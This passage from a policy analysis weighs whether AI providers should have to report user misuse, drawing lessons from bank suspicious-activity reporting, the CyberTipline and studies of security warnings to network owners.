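The last of these doesn't require the bank to identify a crime. The words "has reason to suspect" mean a bank can break the rule by missing what it should have noticed, whereas the federal duty to report child abuse material requires actual knowledge.

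The bank sends its report to FinCEN within 30 days of detecting the facts, or within 60 if it needs the time to identify a suspect. If the crime needs immediate attention, such as ongoing laundering, the bank must also telephone the police or another suitable agency at once. It keeps the supporting documents for five years and hands them to investigators on request.

In return, the law protects the bank from lawsuits over the report, even if the rule did not require one. Nobody at the bank may reveal that the report exists. If a customer's lawyer subpoenas it, the bank must refuse and tell FinCEN about the subpoena.

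The UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 is harsher. It sets no minimum sum for reporting. Bank employees can go to prison for up to five years if they fail to report a suspicion, and for up to two years if they tip off the customer. A UK bank can also ask the National Crime Agency for consent before it makes a suspicious payment, and may go ahead if it hears nothing within seven working days.

Criminals often spread money across several banks so that each sees only a harmless-looking part. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act therefore lets financial institutions that register with FinCEN voluntarily share information about possible laundering or terrorism, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), more than 7,200 institutions had registered in fiscal 2025, and they mentioned such exchanges in over 65,480 suspicious activity reports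 (SARs), up from 48,223 the year before. These made up only about 1.4 per cent of all SARs.

### How many reports the police use

The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large US banks, found that banks filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports in 2017 and that law enforcement followed up on only about 4 per cent of them.

FinCEN's account is very different. Investigators and regulators searched its database of bank reports 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, searched it in 94 per cent of their cases. In 88.6 per cent of the cases they opened, they found at least one filing linked to the main suspect. The FBI arrested 5,957 people whom it had connected to such filings.

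Both accounts can be true, because an officer can read a SAR in the database without contacting the bank, and the bank would then count that report as ignored. But FinCEN's figures probably overstate how useful the reports are. They include routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000, and a filing about a suspect may have added nothing to the case. In a FinCEN survey of database users, 91 per cent of respondents called the information valuable, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit what the survey can show.

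The share of investigations that start with a filing is more telling. In fiscal 2025, 11.7 per cent of new IRS criminal cases began with a bank filing of any kind. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, attributes all of these cases to SARs, but FinCEN's breakdown puts the SAR share at a little over 10 per cent. SARs therefore seem to help mostly with people investigators already suspect.

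In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that 72 per cent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank filings in investigations. GAO also reported an estimate by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) that doubling the dollar threshold for suspicious activity reports would have cut their number by 21 per cent in 2018. Industry groups favoured raising the threshold, but law enforcement agencies feared losing information.

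The GAO later found that the police looked at only about 5.4 per cent of routine cash reports over roughly a decade, according to RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Critics often cite this figure, but it does not include SARs.

The dispute persists partly because the agencies keep poor records. GAO found that FinCEN receives limited data on how the police use bank filings, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). Banks are told even less, and in 2019 GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that they got some feedback on the usefulness of their reports, but not regularly or broadly. A bank can't learn to write better reports if it never finds out which ones helped, and AI providers would have the same problem without feedback from the police.

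### FinCEN's changes in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, FinCEN tried to reduce the number of pointless reports. Its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) says that a transaction is not suspicious just because it is close to the $10,000 cash threshold. It also says that banks need not separately review a customer after filing a SAR, or document a decision not to file one. A Treasury official said the aim was to "de-prioritize low-value activity" (FinCEN (2025)).

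None of these answers changed the law. Banks had come to treat FinCEN's earlier suggestions as requirements, so the worry that AI companies would do the same with the guidelines in Canada's Bill C-34 has a precedent.

The answer on documentation conflicts with a safeguard discussed earlier, which is for AI providers to keep a written record of each serious case in which they decide not to notify anyone. A bank saves work by not keeping such a record, but an examiner who later finds an unreported transaction may be unable to tell whether the bank considered it or overlooked it.

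In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader rule on how banks organise their anti-money-laundering programmes. It would let banks move resources from low-risk to high-risk customers and would reserve significant penalties for serious or systemic failures to carry out those programmes, according to Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). The consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the proposal would not change the SAR requirements. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July.

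Regulators still impose large fines. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that in August FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, a record for a brokerage.

### Why a heavier fine can make reports less useful

The economist Előd Takáts offered an explanation for pointless reports long before these changes, in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). He modelled a bank that can check a transaction and receive a private signal, informative but sometimes wrong, of whether it is money laundering. The authority sees only whether the bank filed a report, and thorough investigations are expensive, so it wants to concentrate on the most likely cases. It fines the bank if it discovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

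Suppose ten of a bank's 1,000 transactions are money laundering. Checking a transaction costs the bank $10, and each check is right nine times in ten. The checks flag 108 transactions as suspicious, nine of them correctly, and miss one case of laundering among the other 892. Filing a report costs $50. Laundering that the bank doesn't report has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered, and the police have time to investigate 50 transactions.

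| Fine | Cost of filing each report | Expected fine for not reporting an ordinary-looking transaction | What the bank reports | Laundering cases the police find, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $50 | $0.11 | Nothing, because the checks cost more than the fines they would avoid | 0.5 |
| $4 million | $50 | $45 | The 108 suspicious transactions | 4.2 |
| $10 million | $50 | $112 | All 1,000 transactions | 0.5 |
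| $10 million | $150, including a $100 fee | $112 | The 108 suspicious transactions | 4.2 |

With a $4 million fine, the bank saves money by not reporting transactions that look ordinary, but with a $10 million fine, reporting everything is cheaper. The reports then include all ten cases of laundering, but the police are no better at finding them than if they had picked 50 transactions at random. Society is worse off than with no fine, because the bank has paid for checks and reports that help nobody.

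The last row shows why Takáts recommends charging for reports. Each unnecessary report makes the others less informative, but the bank that files it is not the one harmed. A fee makes the bank keep its weakest suspicions to itself, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole. Takáts would also consider lower fines, or a period without fines for banks with good reporting records.

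The model also implies that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. The police investigate those crimes harder, so they are more likely to discover that a bank failed to report them, and a smaller fine is enough to make banks report.

#### Whether the evidence fits

US data fit the theory. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and banks filed far more reports. Money laundering prosecutions, however, peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports whether or not anything was suspicious. But prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as a shift in focus to terrorism after September 2001.

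Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks doesn't always have this effect. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reports before and after inspections. Banks reported more after an inspection, especially if the authority then took action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can criticise how a bank makes its decisions, whereas the fine in Takáts's model punishes a single wrong decision, however carefully the bank made it. This is a reason to inspect how AI providers review flagged conversations rather than fine them heavily for each case they miss.

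#### What the model implies for a planned shooting

The pressure to report too much could be stronger in case D than in banking. Most unreported laundering is never discovered, but after a mass shooting, investigators will probably look for the killer's conversations with chatbots.

In the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users, reviewers discarded about 99,000 flagged cases, of which nine, or about one in 11,000, were real plans. If a report costs $50 and every attack reveals that the provider failed to report it, a fine above roughly $550,000 would make reporting all of those cases cheaper than risking the fine. The police would then receive about 100,000 reports, and fewer than one in a thousand would be correct, compared with 7.5 per cent when the provider reported only the cases its reviewers kept.

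The largest services already face a higher maximum fine than that for failing to report child abuse material, but only if the failure is knowing and wilful. The same condition in a law on reporting threats would protect a provider whose reviewer had honestly judged a conversation harmless, which would remove most of the incentive to report everything.

AI providers might also write reports much faster than banks have. A Bank Policy Institute survey found that banks spend an average of 21.41 hours on each SAR, against FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. An AI provider could have its own model draft a report in seconds. Takáts predicted that technology would lower the cost of reporting and that governments might then need to charge higher fees. Requiring an employee to read the conversation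 and sign the report would have a similar effect to a fee, and would look better than charging companies when they warn the police about a murder.

Two of the model's assumptions are less true of AI. Takáts assumed that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew, but an AI provider can save the conversation, and a court can read it and judge whether staying silent was reasonable. Takáts also assumed that a short report can't convey how suspicious the bank is. If an AI provider sends the user's words, the police can sort strong cases from weak ones, though a law requiring it to send them could violate the Fourth Amendment.

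### The CyberTipline

US platforms send reports of child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Just over 300 companies filed all but about 170,000 of these, and five companies accounted for more than three-quarters of the total.

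NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it gives the police enough to act on, usually details of the user, the images and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it lacks such details or concerns an image that has already spread widely. In 2025 it counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. These add up to about 23.3 million, more than the total of 21.3 million reports, and NCMEC does not explain the difference, so the share that police could act on was between 81 and 88 per cent. Police did not necessarily investigate every referral.

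NCMEC also uses staff and software to look for the most urgent cases. In 2025 it passed on more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Supporters of a tipline for violent threats want this kind of sorting, but it has not always given the police what they need.

For the Stanford study *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed platforms, NCMEC and the police. They found that officers were overwhelmed and struggled to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a user who had uploaded one illegal image, and only an investigation would reveal that one of the users was abusing a child. Many platforms left important parts of the reporting form blank, or didn't say that an image was a widely shared meme. NCMEC had trouble improving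 its technology, and legal limits on opening files that no company employee had viewed caused further delays.

In 2024, Congress extended platforms' reporting duty to enticement and child sex trafficking through the REPORT Act. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158 per cent, to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose by 323 per cent. NCMEC attributes much of the increase in trafficking reports to the Act. More than 800 of the enticement reports described an offender who had travelled to meet a child. A duty can therefore bring serious cases to the authorities' attention, though the totals don't show how many of them the platforms would have reported anyway.

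### What AI companies have reported

Reports that mentioned generative AI rose from 67,000 in 2024 to 1.5 million in 2025. The table shows the breakdown from NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. All the figures are minimums.

| What the report described | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Material that Amazon found in AI training data | 1.1 million |
| Material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
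| Users who used AI on an abuse file, for instance to alter it, with no text prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote prompts to try to generate abuse material | 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |

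Amazon's reports contained nothing that the police could act on. The company had scanned training data gathered from outside sources, so it did not know who had made or uploaded the images. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes a statement in which Amazon said it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up a separate channel for these reports to avoid diluting its others. The head of the CyberTipline, Fallon McNulty, still called the volume "an outlier" and said it raised questions about where the data came from and what safeguards Amazon had, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

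The reports also misled the public. The CyberTipline's form has a box marked "Generative AI", and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies tick it for different reasons. All 380,000 of Amazon's reports from early 2025 concerned known images that its software had matched, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Many people had taken the figures for that period as evidence of a flood of AI-made abuse images. A form for reporting AI misuse would need to separate what a user did from what the company found in its own data.

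Amazon was not the only AI company whose reports lacked detail. NCMEC named twelve companies that each filed at least 100 reports in 2025 and left out the information needed to locate the offence in more than half of them. The list included Amazon's AI services, Character Technologies, Invoke AI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, so AI companies evidently can file reports that police can use to locate an offence. NCMEC tells companies when their reports consistently lack substance, and it saw significant improvements from Amazon's AI services and xAI in early 2026. Naming companies that file poor reports and telling them what is missing may therefore improve reporting more than a larger fine would.

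### Where AI providers differ from banks

A bank checks a customer's identity before opening an account and learns what is normal for that customer. It needs this knowledge to judge whether a transaction is out of character. An AI provider often knows much less. If the user comes through a deployer, the provider could report the safety identifier and the deployer's name, and the police could then get the user's identity from the deployer through the usual legal process. Making every user prove their identity would produce better reports, but it would also take anonymity away from hundreds of millions of people to identify a few.

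Bank records are also easier to search and compare. A transaction has a date, an amount and named parties, so an investigator can match it with another bank's report years later. SARs can therefore be useful even if nobody reads them when they arrive, whereas a report about a planned shooting is useful mainly if someone reads it before the attack.

An archive of people's violent remarks would be far more intrusive than an archive of their payments, and officials might be tempted to use it for other purposes. US lawmakers have already alleged that FinCEN and the FBI conducted what the lawmakers called "dragnet searches", circulating broad search criteria and encouraging banks to report customers who matched them, according to Coin Center's *Congress wants answers on agency surveillance of Americans’ bank accounts*.

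The ordinary 30-day deadline would be too long to help in case D or in case B, the stolen key. FinCEN has a faster service for victims of online fraud, through which it alerts its counterparts abroad so they can freeze stolen money. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the service in fiscal 2025. FinCEN's partners froze about half of this and returned $95.5 million to victims. An AI reporting law would need a similar urgent channel, separate from any database that investigators search later.

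The rules on sharing between banks would transfer more easily. AI providers already exchange some tips, and a version of section 314(b) could protect them when they warn one another about a banned user who moves to another provider's model. It would have to let them share at least some of what the user wrote, because network addresses and account details may not show why the user is dangerous.

Bank secrecy rules allow the kind of notice that a deployer wants. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued in September with four banking regulators, confirmed that a bank may discuss suspicious transactions with the customer and say that it is closing the account over suspected fraud. The bank may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report, although the regulators accept that a customer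 who knows the rules may guess.

An AI law could make the same distinction. In case A, the provider could tell the bank that a particular end user had asked for malware, and when, without saying whether it had also told the police. This works less well in case D, because a money launderer who guesses that a bank has filed a report may move the money elsewhere, but someone planning a shooting may act sooner.

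## Whether organisations act on warnings: evidence from telecoms and network security

A deployer that receives an accurate notice about a stolen key still has to revoke it. Telecoms companies and security researchers have sent similar warnings for years to the owners of infected cameras, badly configured servers and outdated websites. Several studies counted how many owners then fixed the problem, and most compared them with owners who got no warning. Warnings usually increased the share who fixed it, but often only slightly.

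### What telecoms companies must tell their customers

Germany has the telecoms rule closest to a deployer notice. Section 169 of its Telecommunications Act applies when a provider learns that a customer's system is causing a disturbance, such as spam that criminals send from an infected computer. The provider must tell the customer without delay if it already knows who the customer is and, where feasible, suggest technical tools for finding and removing the fault. It may redirect some of the customer's traffic to deliver the warning, and restrict or block the connection if the customer doesn't fix the problem promptly. Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie und zur Regelung wesentlicher Grundzüge des Informationssicherheitsmanagements* (2025), Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, can order such restrictions to avert serious dangers.

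The EU's rule concerns threats that may not have caused harm yet. The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 required telecoms companies to tell users what they could do about a significant security threat. In October 2024 the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, replaced this with a similar duty that also covers other sectors, including cloud computing. The directive relies on national laws to take effect, and Germany's came into force only on 6 December 2025, according to SZA's *Current developments in Cybersecurity* (2026).

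A 2007 US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rule required carriers to report breaches of customer data to the FBI and the Secret Service first, then wait seven business days before telling customers, so that investigators could work undisturbed. In December 2023 the FCC voted to drop the compulsory wait, although investigators could still ask for a delay. A federal appeals court upheld the new rule in August 2025.

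Internet providers also have voluntary codes on infected devices, such as Australia's icode of 2010 and the US Anti-Bot Code of Conduct of 2012. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, found that such documents give much the same advice: educate customers, detect infections, notify the people affected and help them clean up.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Status in 2026 |
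|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Act, section 169 (Germany) | The provider learns that a customer's system is causing a disturbance, or the BSI warns it of a specific risk to a customer | The customer, if known | Without delay | In force |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 (EU), which replaced the communications code's rule | A significant cyber threat | Users who may be affected | Without undue delay | In force through national laws |
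| FCC data breach rule (US), as revised in 2023 | The carrier reasonably determines that a breach of customer data has occurred | The FCC, FBI and Secret Service, then customers unless harm is unlikely | Seven business days for the agencies; 30 days at most for customers | Upheld on appeal in 2025 |
| Codes on infected devices | Signs of an infection | The subscriber | Usually none | Voluntary |

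Until now, German law has required only telecoms companies to pass the BSI's warnings on to customers, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. A bill that Germany notified to the EU in May 2026 would place similar duties on digital services, according to the European Commission's *Act to Strengthen Cybersecurity* (2026). The bill's explanatory memorandum, available in Czech as the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Návrh zákona o posílení kybernetické bezpečnosti*, asserts, without giving figures, that hosting and cloud companies very often fail to pass on the BSI's warnings because no law requires it.

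The bill's examples are hacked email accounts, servers and websites, but an AI model that customers reach over the internet could well count as a digital service. A provider that found someone using a deployer's stolen key to attack others might then have to tell the deployer without delay, as supporters of a duty want in case B. The bill would do little for case A, in which a bank's customer asks for malware, because the bank's own systems are working properly.

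### Warnings from a customer's own internet provider

Çetin and colleagues worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers. Some customers had devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and other connected equipment. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with infected devices to three groups. The provider emailed 40. It emailed another 40 and placed their connections in a "walled garden", which blocked all but 41 websites and showed a page explaining the infection. It did not notify the remaining 43 for two weeks.

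After 14 days, 92 per cent of the restricted customers were free of Mirai, compared with 77 per cent of those who got only an email and 74 per cent of those who got no warning. The typical infection lasted 26 hours in the restricted group, 74 hours in the email group and 66 hours in the unwarned group. The researchers concluded that restriction worked, but they found no measurable effect from email alone.

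So many unwarned customers lost the infection partly because Mirai disappears when someone switches the device off and on again. The groups were also small. About seven more customers in the restricted group, and about one more in the email group, lost the infection than would have at the unwarned group's rate, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from email.

A larger study suggests that email does help. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, 2019) followed 1,688 customers of a medium-sized provider who ran servers that attackers could use to flood other people's websites with traffic. The problem went away for 87 per cent of the customers whose connections the provider restricted, 76 per cent of those it only emailed, and just over half of those it did not contact. Many of the servers were visible only briefly, so some may have been counted as fixed when they were not.

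Businesses may be slower than households to fix such problems. The provider in the Mirai study did not warn its 62 infected business customers. Only 58 per cent of them were clean after two weeks, and the typical infection lasted 198 hours, three times as long as among unwarned households. Çetin and colleagues suggest that businesses restart their devices less often. The provider never restricted business connections either, so the study can't show how businesses would have responded to a warning or a restriction.

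Google's position when it warns owners of hacked websites is closer to an AI provider's, because Google can make a site lose visitors. When it only marked a hacked site in its search results, 43 per cent of owners cleaned up the site. The figure was 55 per cent when Google also showed warnings in people's browsers and emailed the site's registered contact, and over 75 per cent when it could directly contact the person running the site. Those people had signed up for Google's tools for website owners and were probably more attentive than most, so direct contact may not explain the whole difference. More than 12 per cent of the cleaned sites were hacked again within 30 days, often because the owner had removed the malware without fixing the weakness that let the attacker in.

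### Warnings from strangers

An AI provider may have no previous relationship with a hospital that it warns about an attack. Security researchers are in the same position when they find weaknesses in other people's systems.

For *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) scanned the internet for three problems: publicly reachable industrial control systems, servers and routers with gaps in their firewalls, and machines that attackers could use to flood websites with traffic. They randomly divided thousands of contacts for the affected networks into groups. Some groups got a short email and others a detailed one. For other groups, the researchers told a computer emergency response team (CERT), which coordinates responses to security problems, and left it to pass on the warning. They compared the results with a group that got no message or, for the firewalls, with the rate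 of repairs before the warnings.

Detailed emails sent directly to network operators worked best. After two weeks, operators who received one were 2.4 times as likely as the comparison group to have fixed at least one firewall, and three times as likely to have secured a control system. But no more than 18 per cent of any group had fixed anything, and fewer than 60 per cent of those who acted had secured all their machines. The emails made no noticeable difference for machines used in flooding attacks, perhaps because their owners had ignored earlier warnings.

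Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, divided nearly 45,000 vulnerable websites into five equal groups. They sent warnings about the first group to standard addresses such as security@, about the second to the contacts in the public register of domain names, about the third to hosting companies, and about the fourth to computer emergency response teams (CERTs) and similar bodies. They sent no warnings about the fifth. The researchers could confirm that only 2,064 of 35,832 reports (5.8 per cent) had reached anyone. About 40 per cent of the owners who read a report fixed the problem, but about three-quarters of all the sites were still vulnerable a month later.

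Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues followed up with a study of where warnings fail, *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018). They contacted the owners of more than 20,000 websites. Some sites had left a private store of program code open to the public, and others ran outdated versions of WordPress, software for building websites. One group of owners received an email with a trackable image that could show whether they had opened it. In that group, the owners of at least 490 of the 1,548 sites with exposed code opened the email, and 129 of those read the full report. Three-quarters of those 129 fixed the problem.

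The table gives the main results. "Fixed" means that the researchers could no longer see the problem from outside.

| Study and problem | Fixed after a warning | Fixed without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Çetin and colleagues, Mirai infections | 77% by email, 92% with restriction | 74% |
| Çetin, servers open to abuse | 76% by email, 87% with restriction | Over half |
| Li and colleagues, firewall gaps | Up to 18% | About 7% |
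| Stock and colleagues, WordPress in 2016 | About 26% | At most 3 points lower |
| Stock and colleagues, exposed code | 24% | 13% |
| Stock and colleagues, WordPress in 2017 | 17% | 14% |

The results of later campaigns varied widely. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos (2025), in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?*, reviewed ten notification studies published between 2014 and 2024. In one of the two most recent, about 30 per cent of contacted websites removed malicious PDF files. In the other, only 2.25 per cent of more than 15,000 systems that manage connected devices became secure. The reviewers found that locating the right contact was still the main difficulty.

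### Channel, sender and detail

Intermediaries often failed to pass warnings on. Two days after the firewall warnings, 9.8 per cent of the contacts to whom Li and colleagues had sent detailed emails had fixed something. The figure was 3.1 per cent where a national CERT was supposed to pass on the message and 1.4 per cent where the US CERT was. One national CERT said it had never received anything from its US counterpart. The five largest hosting companies in the 2016 study by Stock and colleagues hosted about a quarter of the vulnerable sites, and none of them reacted.

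Contacting owners directly was also difficult. In the 2018 study, 85 per cent of the first emails to security@ addresses bounced, and Gmail's spam filter appeared to catch many others. Phone calls, letters and social media messages did not work noticeably better than email.

A German experiment from 2021 had far more success with letters. Maaß and colleagues wrote to the owners of websites that were breaking data protection rules by mishandling visitors' network addresses. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos report that letters succeeded in 76 per cent of cases and emails in 34 per cent. But the letters came from legal researchers and warned of a breach of the law, while the emails came from computer scientists and warned of a privacy problem. The gap therefore reflects the sender and the legal risk as well as the use of paper.

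Stock and colleagues also found that hosting companies were more likely to act on a warning from Germany's national CERT than on one from the researchers. A cryptographic signature, which proves who sent an email, gave no clear benefit.

Li and colleagues found that detailed emails were over 50 per cent more effective than short ones two days after the warnings, but the gap then narrowed and could have been due to chance. People who got short messages also asked more questions, mainly about how the researchers had found the problem. All five who asked about flooding attacks wanted logs as evidence. Translating the warnings backfired, because some German and Dutch recipients suspected that a message from an American university in their own language was a scam.

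Simpler instructions made no clear difference in the Mirai study. Some customers ran antivirus software on a computer when the infected device was a camera. The provider often couldn't tell them which device was infected, so it could give only general advice.

### What this means for a deployer notice

An AI provider has a large advantage over the researchers because it already has an account and an email address for each deployer. It loses that advantage if nobody reads the email sent there. The separate security contact suggested earlier would prevent many of the failures in these studies, especially if the provider tested it occasionally.

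The provider should write to this contact directly, even if the deployer bought the model through a cloud company. German law similarly requires the BSI to tell whoever is responsible for a vulnerable system it finds, and to turn to the service provider only if it can't readily identify whoever is responsible. An attacked organisation that has never dealt with the AI provider may mistake the message for a scam, so the provider could send a copy to the national CERT and include a case number that the organisation can check there. But it shouldn't rely on the CERT to deliver the warning.

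A stolen-key notice with the details suggested earlier would be more precise than anything the internet provider could tell the owners of infected cameras. The message itself should contain the essential facts, since most people who opened the 2018 emails never looked at the full report. One reminder is probably worthwhile. In that study, a first reminder after two weeks prompted more repairs but a second did not, and Li and colleagues saw no benefit from a reminder after a month.

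### Whether a warning needs a consequence

The Mirai study is the best evidence that adding a consequence to a warning helps, but the earlier example of stolen keys shows the harm this could do. A provider's software flagged 900 stolen keys and 990 that had not been stolen. If the owners responded to warnings as those with exposed code did, they would revoke about 216 of the stolen keys within six weeks, including 117 they would have revoked anyway. Suspending every flagged key would block all 900 stolen keys on the first day, but it would also cut off 990 customers who had done nothing wrong.

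Real deployers would probably respond better than that, because they pay for the thief's requests. Still, six weeks is far too long when an intruder can take over a company's systems in hours.

A provider could warn the deployer immediately and suspend only the suspicious key if nobody confirmed within a few hours that the traffic was legitimate. A bank might still lose a chatbot that depended on that key, so the provider could first limit spending or block requests from unfamiliar addresses. OpenAI and Microsoft already warn customers that they could lose access, but these warnings mostly concern what a customer's users do.

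The internet provider's method for restoring access is also worth copying. Customers could leave the walled garden by describing what they had fixed, but after two restrictions within 30 days they had to ask the provider's staff to release them. An AI provider would need to check that the person asking for access was not the thief, ideally through the separate security contact.

Çetin and colleagues doubt that many internet providers will adopt walled gardens, because providers have little incentive. They have to handle help desk calls from customers who lose their connection, while most of the benefit goes to strangers whom the infected devices would have attacked. AI providers have a similar reason to avoid interrupting paying customers, and a law that required only an email would not remove it.

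An AI provider can't restrict an attacked organisation's systems, and wouldn't want to restrict a hospital's if it could. The German letters suggest that legal risk can motivate people instead. A hospital that ignores a specific warning and then loses patients' records may have to explain itself to a data protection regulator, and the provider could say so in its notice.

### Where the comparison breaks down

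An infected camera keeps sending traffic that outsiders can detect, so Çetin and colleagues could check whether owners had removed the infection without having to ask them. They had to watch for another three weeks to be reasonably sure. An AI provider can check just as easily whether a deployer has revoked a stolen key. In both cases the right response is clear, and acting on a correct warning harms almost nobody.

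In case A, the bank has to judge a person's intentions, and it may be right to do nothing. A bank that closed every reported account would get a perfect score in an experiment like these, even if half the customers were innocent. A penalty for failing to act would encourage banks to do this. The law could instead require the bank to reply with what it checked and decided, although a careless bank could send the same reply every time.

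The experiments are even less useful for case C, because an employer that approved the use of its customer records has nothing to fix. They have almost no bearing on case D, because a person planning a shooting does not want to be stopped, unlike the owner of an infected camera, who wants the infection removed.

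## Whether a duty would lead providers to stop looking

If the law punishes providers for failing to report misuse they know about, but not misuse they don't know about, every conversation they store and every flag their staff read adds to their legal risk. They can lower that risk by storing and reading less, but they would then notice less misuse. A duty to notify could therefore leave deployers, victims and the police with fewer warnings than they get now, when providers mostly search for misuse by choice.

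This argument assumes that the duty depends on knowledge, and that it costs the provider more than the provider gains from looking.

### What looking costs under different rules

Suppose a provider can handle its business traffic in two ways. It can block suspicious requests automatically and delete all the traffic, which costs $1 million a year and saves it $2.5 million in fraud, stolen computing time and lost customers. Or it can block the same requests but store the traffic for 30 days and have employees review what the software flags, which costs $2 million a year and saves $4 million.

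The reviewers find 200 cases a year that a new law would make the provider report, and each report costs $5,000 in staff and lawyers' time. They also wrongly dismiss two cases, each of which carries a $1 million fine. A provider that only blocks and deletes is assumed to have no knowledge in the legal sense.

| Rule | Yearly gain from storing and reviewing | Yearly gain from blocking and deleting | Better choice for the provider |
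|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $2 million | $1.5 million | Review |
| Actual knowledge, with fines for honest mistakes | –$1 million | $1.5 million | Delete |
| Actual knowledge, with fines only for wilful silence | $1 million | $1.5 million | Delete |
| Reasonable monitoring, with fines for honest mistakes | –$1 million | –$4.5 million | Review |

The last row adds a 30 per cent chance that a regulator finds the provider wasn't looking and fines it $20 million. Reviewing becomes the better choice again, but the provider now loses money either way, so it might raise prices or turn away risky customers.

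The third row is the closest to the federal duty on child sexual abuse material. In that row, the provider stops reviewing solely because of the cost of the reports, and the gap is only $500,000. If each report cost $100 instead of $5,000, the provider would keep reviewing. An automated message about a stolen key could cost that little, so a duty to send one should have little effect on how hard providers look. A report about a planned shooting takes hours of an employee's time, so providers have a stronger incentive to avoid finding one.

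### How businesses can already limit what providers know

Several providers offer arrangements under which they learn less about a customer's traffic. Businesses asked for these arrangements to protect information such as health records and legal advice. The arrangements are not evidence that providers are avoiding a duty to notify, which mostly doesn't exist yet. But a provider that wanted to know less could offer them to more customers.

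| Arrangement | Who can have it | Detection that remains | What the provider gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's zero data retention | API customers that OpenAI approves | Automatic checks on each request, and a scan of uploaded images and files for child abuse | Stored prompts and answers, and with them most patterns across requests |
| OpenAI's Modified Abuse Monitoring | API customers that OpenAI approves | The same checks and scan | Prompts and answers in its abuse logs, though some features still store them |
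| Anthropic's zero data retention | Businesses that Anthropic approves; on its Fable 5 models, only for internal applications and for a limited time | Real-time classifiers, whose results Anthropic keeps | Stored prompts and answers, except where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse |
| Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring | Azure customers that meet extra criteria and apply | Automatic detection and email notices | Human review |

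A customer that applies to Microsoft must confirm that it will run its own safeguards and that it understands the risks. A Microsoft support moderator, replying to Eight's question in *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form* (2025), explained that the customer takes on responsibility for finding misuse and should have content filters, logs and an incident plan. The deployer then has the best evidence, while Microsoft has only a classifier's score that none of its employees can check.

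Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example of what providers can miss when they check each exchange separately. A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)). Each question looks harmless alone. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen credentials are hard to spot unless the provider can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

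Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system Anthropic announced there, would restore much of that detection while leaving the evidence with the customer. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage. Anthropic's software searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and sends its flags straight to the customer, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read them. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 businesses, including the largest US banks.

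In case B, the stolen key, this effectively gives the deployer notice. It does much less for a hospital that the thief attacks, because the hospital depends on the customer to pass on the warning. Lior predicted that AI companies facing a duty would make conversations inaccessible unless a classifier flagged them. Anthropic's system goes further, since even flagged conversations can stay with the customer. A court would have to decide whether a company "knows" what its software has reported to someone else.

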